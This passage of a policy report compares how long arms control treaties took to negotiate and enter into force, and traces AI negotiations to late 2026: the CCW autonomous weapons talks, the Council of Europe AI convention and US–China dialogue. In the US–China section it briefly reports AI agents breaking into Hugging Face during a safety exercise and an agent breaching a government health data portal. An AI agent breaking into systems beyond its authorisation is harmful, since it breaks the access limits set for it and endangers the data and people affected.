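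About 162 states remain in the treaty. Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict of its own, so not every threatened government has reached Poland's conclusion. Stronger verification would probably not have kept the five countries in. They were worried about Russia, which was never a party, so inspections would not have covered its mines.

### The Oslo Process on cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and can kill civilians years later. Governments had discussed the problem for decades before Israel used the weapons on a large scale in southern Lebanon in July and August 2006. When the CCW's members met again that November, about 30 countries called for action, but the members agreed only to more expert discussions. On the last day of the meeting, 17 November, Norway announced that it would start talks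 outside the CCW.

Norway and its partners followed much the same method as Canada had. The first conference met in Oslo on 22 and 23 February 2007, where 46 states committed themselves to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. Further conferences followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. States had to support a declaration from the Wellington meeting to take part in the final conference in Dublin, according to the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012). That conference opened on 19 May 2008, and on 30 May all 107 participating states adopted the convention without a vote. Ninety-four states signed it in Oslo that December. The convention needed 30 ratifications to enter into force, which it did on 1 August 2010.

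The organisers also kept control of the draft. Borrie (2008) explains in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* that Norway, Ireland, New Zealand and four others rewrote the draft between meetings, judging for themselves how much support each proposal had, whereas delegations in the chemical weapons talks had filled a shared text with brackets. At Wellington the organisers left the text unchanged and put the proposed amendments in a separate document, so a delegation could record an objection without making the draft look disputed.

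The hardest question was which weapons to ban. The 2007 declaration had covered those that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", and France, Britain and others argued that their more reliable models did not cause such harm. Several governments wanted to exempt bombs that destroy themselves if they fail to explode. Researchers weakened the case for this exemption at the Vienna conference, where they presented test results and surveys from Lebanon showing that one such bomb, the M85, still left dangerous duds. The final text exempts only weapons with fewer than ten relatively heavy bombs, each of which must be able to pick out a single target and disable itself if it fails.

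American allies were also worried about fighting alongside the United States, which had stayed out of the talks and pressed them on the subject. They won Article 21, which lets parties join military operations with countries that use cluster munitions. Campaigners sharply criticised the clause. Verification is weaker than in the mine treaty. Parties report on themselves and can ask one another for explanations, but the convention has no set procedure for sending a fact-finding mission.

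China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Ukraine is not a party either, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Lithuania withdrew from the convention in March 2025.

The CCW's members meanwhile tried to negotiate their own rules on cluster munitions. In November 2007 they agreed to "negotiate a proposal" and set aside seven weeks for it in the following year. The United States, Russia and China all took part, but the talks ended without an agreement in November 2011, five years after Norway's announcement. The treaty negotiated without the main users had entered into force less than four years after that announcement.

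### What governments gave up for speed

Having few parties helped most after signature. The 1963 test ban needed three ratifications to enter into force, and the INF Treaty needed two. But even two parties can struggle to agree, and the United States and the Soviet Union took from 1981 to 1987 to reach the INF Treaty. A treaty with few parties also leaves other countries free to do what it forbids, and in these cases the most important of those countries was China.

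The narrow scope of the 1963 test ban did more than anything else to speed up its negotiation, because it left out underground tests, which the negotiators could not agree on. In the INF Treaty, the narrow scope mainly simplified inspections. Narrowing a treaty is reasonable when what remains is valuable by itself, as an end to most fallout was. It is more doubtful when governments can move the banned activity elsewhere, as the nuclear powers did by testing underground.

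All four treaties drew on earlier work. By July 1963 the negotiators had already discussed nearly every argument about testing. The Austrian draft on mines reused parts of existing treaties, and the organisers of the cluster munitions talks could copy the mine treaty. Fourteen months, the time from Axworthy's speech to the signing of the mine treaty, is therefore too low an estimate for a treaty on a subject that governments have never negotiated.

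Shocks had less predictable effects. The Cuban missile crisis came nine months before the Moscow talks, and the war in Lebanon three months before Norway's announcement. But the Bikini accident of 1954 also caused worldwide alarm, and the test ban took another nine years. It was concluded in 1963 because both governments were willing to accept a version that avoided inspections. The campaign against mines grew more out of years of casualties than any single event, although it drew a great deal of attention when Diana, Princess of Wales, a prominent supporter, died the day before the Oslo conference opened.

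The mine and cluster munitions treaties went ahead without objectors, and so without countries that hold many of the weapons. How much this weakened the treaties depends on whether those countries would have joined under other terms. Delegates in Oslo told Velin that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, so weakening the text to suit the United States would not have brought them in. If the delegates were right, a weaker treaty would have added only the United States among the three major powers. The failure of the CCW's talks on cluster munitions suggests that waiting for everyone to agree would have produced even less.

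Supporters of this method also argue that a ban can influence countries outside it. Maslen and Herby note that two major powers voted against a ban on expanding bullets in 1899, yet most states came to observe it. Wan, Tefera and colleagues recommend the method for autonomous weapons in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. They say the cluster munitions convention has done real harm to the reputations of states that use such munitions. That did not stop Russia or Ukraine from using them.

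A ban that only willing states join can still do those states a lot of good. Mozambique is safer when it clears its own minefields, even if China keeps its stockpile of mines. The test ban and the INF Treaty could not have worked this way, because they were meant to restrain the United States and the Soviet Union, and neither would have accepted the limits without the other.

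## Negotiations about AI itself, 2013 to 2026

Governments have negotiated about AI in three main settings, none of which had produced a treaty in force by the start of December 2026. The oldest talks are in the CCW, the consensus forum on conventional weapons that Canada and Norway bypassed to ban land mines and cluster munitions. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU), adopted a general treaty on AI in 2024. The United States and China have also held their own talks, mostly about accidents and military uses.

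### Autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2023

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that this person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone whose pilot chooses every target from a distance is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

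In November 2013 the CCW's parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following spring, with a mandate only to discuss autonomous weapons. Experts met informally for three years before a review conference in December 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which first met in November 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed the group's eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, international humanitarian law, the law on how wars may be fought, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because machines cannot be held accountable. The principles are not binding, and accepting them does not require a government to change the weapons it is developing.

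The group's members disagreed widely about what should follow. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the options they discussed, which included a binding treaty, a non-binding document, a clarification of existing law and no further measures. The review conference of December 2021 could agree only to continue the discussion. In 2023 the parties gave the group a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by 2026, as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty. The elements would be the possible contents of an agreement, and the mandate left open whether it would be a treaty.

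### The elements of September 2026

The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a rolling text in 2024, as the chemical weapons negotiators had done. The three-year mandate gave delegations ten days of formal meetings a year, or 30 in all, plus informal consultations. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), begins with the understanding that nothing has reached consensus until everything has, so any delegation could reopen an agreed passage until the end.

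The last meeting was on Friday 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the chairman proposed to "stop the clock", which lets delegates work past a deadline while the meeting officially stays on the same day. The delegates adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, so some accounts date the adoption to 4 September and others to 5 September.

The agreed elements define lethal autonomous weapons, affirm that humanitarian law applies to them, and call for enough human judgement and control to comply with that law. They also cover risk reduction and accountability. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the text. It no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, ethics, or whether the weapons are predictable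 and explainable. It also refers only to humanitarian law, while earlier versions referred to international law as a whole. Turkey put on record that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data, though inspectors checking a weapon's software would probably need similar information.

At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned that "another deliberative mandate" would settle nothing, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It claimed that autonomous weapons had big advantages under humanitarian law, and thought that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control.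 Russia, which has a veto in the CCW, also called it the best possible place for the subject and said that taking it elsewhere would be counterproductive. The United States likewise favours national guidelines over binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report. Britain and China both wanted the next mandate to rest on consensus.

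Meanwhile, support for negotiations was growing quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, and in early September Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations. Any of the three 2026 totals might have been enough in a forum that decided by majority vote.

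### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press. Campaigners wanted the parties to finish the negotiations within a year, as Human Rights Watch had urged in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

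Negotiators spent the rest of the week on one sentence, which would set out what the experts would do next. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traced how the wording changed. In the table below, a protocol is an additional treaty attached to the CCW.

| Time | Task under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
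| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

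Løvold clearly wants binding rules, but his account fits the news agencies' reports of a night spent arguing over a few words. A majority had supported the first version. By 2:00 on Saturday its supporters had already dropped any promise of a binding result, and Russia still objected to the verb. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

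Under the final wording, the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Both require consensus, so Russia or the United States alone can block either step.

About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the outcome was a "significant achievement" and that a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people and restrictions on the others, said that the conference had missed an opportunity.

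The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, who also chairs the Working Group on biological weapons, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The events of that week only weakly support this speed objection. All the delegations had accepted a text in September, and most agreed on the next step. A few governments that do not want binding rules blocked it, and they would presumably have objected just as much if the technology had stood still.

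Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had warned that treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026. Even if the experts recommend a protocol in 2028, the parties must still adopt it and 20 of them must ratify it. The CCW's most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, took almost three years from adoption in November 2003 to entry into force in November 2006. If a protocol adopted in late 2028 took as long, it would enter into force in late 2031, eighteen years after the first mandate.

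### A treaty without the objectors

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to be ready to do so. A group of states could invite others to its own conferences, as Norway did for cluster munitions, or the General Assembly could vote to open negotiations. After October's resolution, supporters should be able to win that vote.

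A treaty made this way would most likely leave out the United States, Russia and Israel. Their absence would probably matter more than it did for land mines, because an army that gave up autonomous weapons would get little protection if its enemy kept them. The European states that left the mine ban because of Russia would be unlikely to join early. But Russia has shown no willingness to accept a binding text inside the CCW, so supporters may lose very little by negotiating elsewhere. They would at least get an agreed definition and a standard for criticising other governments.

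Wherever governments negotiate it, such a treaty would cover only part of military AI. Software that recommends targets to a commander, for instance, falls outside the definition because it leaves the final choice to a person. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, thought states might be missing an opportunity to connect the treaty talks with discussions of other military uses of AI.

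### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe took about two years to write a treaty on AI. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence first met in April 2022, and foreign ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024. The process took about four and a half years if counted from November 2019, when an earlier committee began studying whether such a treaty was feasible. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day.

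The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Russia and China, both likely objectors, did not take part. The Council had expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. Harvard International Review cites the view that China has stayed out of the convention because it wants to help write global rules rather than follow Western ones.

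*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank GPPi, points out that the negotiators still had to make concessions to reach consensus. The most important ones limit what the convention covers. Its rules apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Governments must also address the risks from other companies, but they can choose how and must declare their choice. The Dutch government's treaty database reproduces three of these declarations in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway says it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures".

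The convention does not cover national defence, and a government need not apply it to activities that protect national security. With some exceptions, it also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. A government could therefore probably build autonomous weapons, or allow a company to train a dangerous but unreleased model, without breaching the convention.

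#### Twenty-one signatories and one ratification

The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them by member states of the Council. According to the website of Alain Berset, the Council's secretary general, it then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait.

By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it. No government appears to have ratified it since. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU deposited its ratification on 15 May 2026, twenty months after signing.

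The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from member states of the Council of Europe, because the EU is not a member state. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed in its own right. The Council says in a leaflet that all members of the G7 group of rich democracies have signed, which is true only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy. Unless more states sign, the three ratifications have to come from the 15 signatories that are members of the Council, among them Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. If four more ratifications arrived in December 2026, including those three, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027 at the earliest. Its waiting time would then be almost 31 months, longer than its negotiating time.

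This is slow for so low a threshold. The mine ban needed eight times as many ratifications and was in force sooner. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, discusses an explanation by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is legally a treaty but so far works mainly as a statement of values. Governments got most of the credit when they signed. Ratification would add work for ministries and parliaments, and once the convention was in force, a conference of the parties would start to interpret it and monitor how governments carried it out. The conference could not punish anyone but might gradually turn broad wording into specific expectations.

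The United States signed the convention under President Biden, but the Senate has not approved it. Harvard International Review wrote in early 2025 that President Trump's return could make American participation harder.

### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. The officials exchanged views on risks but issued no joint statement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not legally binding and included no way to verify compliance.

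Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in Washington in late September 2026. On 26 September both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House called the wider talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and said a meeting would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House gave no date for opening the channel. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

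Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the two governments could notify each other of serious AI incidents, each would need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report them. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need technical staff for this. Triolo thought a likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent, a program that acts by itself, breaking into computers in the other country. Agents built with OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

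Experts had modest hopes for the dialogue. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it saw the risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

#### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement on military AI in a television interview (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He later said both sides agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a person being involved,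 which would not cover most of what happens in a war.

China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's proposal, as reported, was about AI in general and did not mention military decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted that the official Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, and that the United States at first published no summary of its own. Both governments had therefore endorsed the idea of human control, but only Bessent had described a rule about military decisions.

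Even his broader version might not restrict autonomous weapons much, because a person who switches one on is in some sense involved in whatever it does afterwards. This may help explain why Bessent could announce the agreement on 20 November while American diplomats in Geneva were still resisting binding rules on the same weapons.

Both governments have publicly committed to an incident channel and further talks, but these announcements are not legally binding. VOA had expected the next round of the dialogue at or around the Shenzhen summit. Neither AsiaOne nor The Straits Times mentions such a round or reports that the channel has opened. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

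### What each route produced for the time spent

| Route | Time counted | Results | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 13 years (November 2013 to November 2026) | Eleven principles, a set of agreed elements, a mandate to elaborate an instrument by 2028 | Nothing binding |
| Council of Europe | 2 years and 1 month (April 2022 to May 2024), then 2 years and 3 months of waiting since September 2024 | A complete treaty with 21 signatories | One ratification, not in force |
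| United States and China | 2½ years (May 2024 to November 2026) | One round of talks in 2024, declarations by the two presidents, plans for a dialogue and an incident channel | Nothing binding, no public sign that the channel is working |

By this measure the Council of Europe did best, with a full treaty text in about two years. The CCW produced one agreed document on substance after six years and another after almost seven more. But its parties met very little. The 2026 elements came from 30 days of formal meetings spread over three years, less than twice the length of the conference that finished the mine ban. Governments could have met more often if they had wanted a faster result.

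The quicker agreements also required less of governments. The Council of Europe's members left defence out of their treaty and let each government decide how to deal with companies. Trump and Xi made promises, but neither has to prove that he is keeping them. In the CCW, supporters of a treaty asked countries that build autonomous weapons to accept legal limits on them, and any one of those countries could block an agreement.

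Some proposed treaties would limit how capable AI systems may become. None of these negotiations tried to do that, so they are only indirect evidence of how long talks on such limits would take. The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed in principle to set up a telephone line for use when something goes wrong.

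## What the durations have in common and what explains them

The table below compares ten treaties, two of which this report has not mentioned before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars all its parties except five recognised nuclear powers from having nuclear weapons. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026. Negotiating time ends when states adopt or sign the text. Adoption sometimes comes months before the treaty opens for signature. "So far" means up to early December 2026.

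| Treaty | Start of formal talks | Opened for signature | Entry into force | First working verification | Negotiating time | Waiting time | Build-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 15 July 1963 (Moscow talks open) | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | Parties' own detectors, already in place | 21 days | 66 days | Close to zero |
| NPT | 17 August 1965 (first American draft) | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 9 February 1972 (first safeguards agreement) | 2 years, 10 months | 1 year, 8 months | 1 year, 11 months for the first state |
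| Biological Weapons Convention | 10 July 1969 (British draft) | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | None | 2 years, 5 months | 2 years, 11½ months | Not begun |
| INF Treaty | 30 November 1981 (Geneva talks open) | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 1 July 1988 | 6 years | 6 months | 7 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Early 1984 (negotiating mandate) | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 1 June 1997 | 8½ years | 4 years, 3½ months | 4 years, 4 months |
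| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 (Geneva talks open) | 24 September 1996 | Not in force | October 2006 (detection of a North Korean test) | 2 years, 8 months | 30 years so far | Almost 10 years |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 12 February 1997 (Vienna meeting) | 3 December 1997 | 1 March 1999 | No inspectorate | 7 months | 15 months | None |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 22 February 2007 (Oslo meeting) | 3 December 2008 | 1 August 2010 | No inspectorate | 15 months | 20 months | None |
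| New START | 19 May 2009 (first full round) | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | April 2011 | 11 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| Council of Europe AI convention | April 2022 (committee's first meeting) | 5 September 2024 | Not in force | No inspectorate | 2 years, 1 month | 2 years, 3 months so far | None |

Earlier start dates are plausible for several treaties, including the 1963 test ban and the Chemical Weapons Convention. For the NPT, the count could begin in December 1961, when the UN General Assembly called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Assembly approved the text six and a half years later.

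Build-up time also depends on which dates are used. In the table, the count for the nuclear test ban starts with the creation of its preparatory commission, for chemical weapons with the first session of the preparatory commission, for the INF Treaty with the start of planning, for New START with signature and for the NPT with entry into force. The test ban's figure falls to just over three years if the count ends in February 2000, when the data centre in Vienna took over from its prototype.

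The median negotiating time is about two years and three months. In six of the ten cases, the wait for entry into force has been longer than the negotiations, so counting only the time to signature can leave out more than half of the total.

### Why nuclear safeguards took longer than the treaty

Verification under the NPT took time to set up, even though an inspectorate already existed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was already inspecting individual reactors. But the treaty required each party without nuclear weapons to conclude its own safeguards agreement with the agency, covering all its nuclear material. The IAEA's members first had to write a model agreement, which they did between June 1970 and early 1971.

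The first parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to open talks on safeguards with the International Atomic Energy Agency within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and bring their agreements into force within another 18 months. Finland met the deadline about three weeks early. Seven members of the European Community took until February 1977, partly because they wanted their own inspectorate, Euratom, to keep its role. North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992. Within months, inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium.

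Richer countries took an average of 9.4 years after joining the NPT to bring a safeguards agreement into force, according to Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities. That is about twice the four and a half years between the first American draft of the treaty and its entry into force. Governments that had already joined the treaty had little reason to hurry. Some of these countries probably had little nuclear material to inspect, so the average may exaggerate the practical problem.

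### Guest's forecast for a US–China agreement

Guest calculated the 9.4 years for a 2023 forecast of how long the United States and China would take to agree on rules for training AI models. The rules would be meant to prevent a catastrophe caused by a model that its developers could not control. He started from five reference classes, or groups of comparable past agreements, and gave each a weight.

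| Reference class | Weight | Mean time | What the time measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| American agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia on strategic nuclear weapons | 10% | 3.4 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
| Safeguards agreements of richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years | Joining the NPT to the agreement's entry into force |
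| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years | First written proposal to signature |
| Those multilateral agreements that concerned security and that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest describes it as the time from the start of formal negotiations to signature, but only the first two classes measure exactly that. The safeguards class measures how long countries took to accept inspections under a treaty they had already joined. The other four classes average about 3.3 years. The last class is part of the one above it, so some agreements count twice, and Guest acknowledges that this makes the figures look less varied than they are.

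Guest then adjusted the estimate to four years, with a 90% interval of two to eight. He expected fear of a catastrophe to make leaders unusually eager to finish, but they might also delay while they learned which safety measures worked best. The four years start from what he calls a risk awareness moment, a surge of concern about extreme risks from AI among the public and policy elites in both countries. He expected talks to follow within months.

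Past shocks give this assumption mixed support. Talks on cluster munitions began within months of the war in Lebanon, but serious test ban talks did not begin until more than four years after the Bikini accident.

Guest also thought it about 70% likely that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be fully in force or the parties would mostly be following it informally. Only the 1963 test ban and the INF Treaty entered into force that quickly. States can comply informally before a treaty enters into force, as China did when it stopped nuclear testing in 1996, but Guest accepted that states that distrusted each other might wait until complex verification was set up. He had not looked into how long that usually takes.

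### More parties, longer waits

Guest took his last two reference classes from Simonelli's data on 168 multilateral agreements (*Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, 2011). She found that security talks took longer when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, while talks on other subjects took less time. The ten treaties can't really test this, because governments made the decisive early proposals for all nine weapons treaties.

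Trade talks offer better evidence on the number of parties. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, examined 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took 28 months on average. They used a hazard model, which estimates how likely talks that are still running are to end in the next short interval. In their model this rate is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …),

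where h₀(t) is a baseline that changes as the talks go on, each x is a feature of the talks, and each β is the estimated effect of that feature. For the logarithm of the number of parties, β is −0.642. Doubling the number of parties therefore multiplies the rate by 2 to the power −0.642, or about 0.64, so at any given moment the talks are 36% less likely to be about to finish. Including countries from more than one region halves the rate.

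Worldwide trade rounds also tended to take longer as the number of participants grew. The first, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months, while the Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months. But Moser and Rose also list a round with 38 participants that took seven months and a later one with 26 that took 22 months, so the agenda must have mattered too.

The number of parties does not explain very well how long the arms control treaties took to negotiate. Talks between two or three governments took 21 days for the 1963 test ban, 11 months for New START and six years for the INF Treaty. The time from signature to entry into force is much more clearly linked to the number of ratifications a treaty needs. These three treaties needed only two or three ratifications and were all in force within ten months, while each of the others took at least 15. However, the Council of Europe's AI convention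 needs only five ratifications and is still not in force.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022) likewise concludes that arms control is more feasible when fewer countries have to take part. But the number of countries needed can grow. The first Trump administration wanted to replace New START with a broader agreement and suggested that China join the process. According to the Congressional Research Service, China refused because it had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia.

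### Verification slows the talks more than ratification

Five of the ten treaties provide for international or mutual inspections: the NPT, the INF Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the comprehensive test ban and New START. These took a median of 34 months to negotiate, compared with 15 months for the other five. This fits Bennett's finding that negotiators are more likely to agree on a text if it has no verification system.

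Inspections may not account for the whole difference. Governments tend to insist on inspections for weapons they consider important, which they would find hard to give up anyway. Scharre and Lamberth think a weapon's military value is the most important factor in whether states want to control it.

New START was quick partly because the two sides had already worked out how to inspect each other. Under START I, their inspectors had been visiting each other's nuclear bases for almost 15 years. Presidents Obama and Medvedev wanted the new treaty ready before START I expired on 5 December 2009, and the negotiators missed that date by only four months. Even so, neither side could inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces for the 16 months between START I's expiry and the first New START inspections in April 2011.

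New START's limited duration of ten years, extendable by up to five, may also have sped up its negotiation. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that, in a random sample of international agreements on various subjects, those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. Governments have less reason to fight over provisions that will soon lapse. Only two of the ten treaties had a fixed term, New START and the NPT (originally 25 years), which is too few to confirm the pattern. The drawback of a fixed term is that a treaty can expire without a replacement, as New START did in 2026.

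#### What the Uppsala analyses can show

Verification has no obvious effect on how long treaties take to enter into force. The median wait is 20 months both for the five treaties with inspections and for the five without. Ten treaties are weak evidence, but a larger study is consistent with this result. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, used an Uppsala University database of 128 arms control agreements to study the ratification gap, the share of signatories that have not ratified. It found no statistically significant link between this gap and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of procedures for disputes and compliance, or whether an agreement had two parties or many. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps.

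The ratification gap is a share of states, though, and is a poor guide to how long a treaty takes. The comprehensive test ban has a gap of only about 5% but has still not entered into force after 30 years. The Arms Trade Treaty, with a gap of 25% in the Uppsala data, has been in force since 2014. In the same data, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran has a gap of 100%, although its negotiators made it a political agreement so that the US Senate would not have to approve it.

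Wan and colleagues used the same database and found that nearly 40% of the agreements have no oversight at all, not even self-reporting or a procedure for raising concerns. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. The 40% is a share of agreements, with one from 1817 counted the same as the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not support the claim in one of the article's headings that 40% of weapons escape oversight.

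Both analyses came out of a two-day online event in April 2026, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*. The centre invited students as well as researchers and practitioners, and its call for applications, *Research Sprint* (2026), suggested a blog post as one possible result. An article introducing the database was still under review when the centre listed it in *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. The analyses are useful for simple counts, but a failure to find an effect in two days, with rough measures, is weak evidence that the effect does not exist.

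*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of how long states took to ratify between 1976 and 2020, found that treaty design matters. States were slower to join treaties with strongly binding obligations, and faster to join those with precise rules or with more powers for outside bodies, such as the power to monitor compliance or settle disputes. Rivalries with other states also slowed them down. Strong verification therefore need not slow ratification, and an independent inspectorate might even speed it up.

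### Domestic politics

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics explains most of the ratification gap, but they say their own result cannot show this. They base this suspicion on earlier research and cases such as the Senate's rejection of the comprehensive test ban. They think strategic calculation and bargaining between ministries matter more than the legislature in China. They also point out that a long wait gives more time for a change of government.

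The ten treaties support part of this. Disputes in the Senate delayed American ratification of both the biological and chemical weapons treaties, but only the first delay could hold up the treaty for other countries, because the chemical weapons treaty could take effect without the United States. Any of 44 countries can hold up the comprehensive test ban by not ratifying it.

Presidents can sometimes win support for a treaty through concessions, usually by strengthening defence in areas the treaty does not cover. Political scientists have called these concessions a *ratification premium*. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, after Obama had promised more than $80 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons laboratories and factories. Kennedy had made a similar bargain over underground testing in 1963. Such concessions can make ratification quicker, but they also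 undo some of the treaty's restraint.

Voters can speed up the talks themselves. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) studied 198 trade negotiations and found that democracies finished faster than autocracies. It suggests that elections act as deadlines. This advantage disappeared when an agreement required new commitments on 19% or more of the provisions in a country's usual trade deals. New START added few requirements to those in START I, but nearly everything in a first treaty limiting AI would be new.

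### Shocks and changes of position

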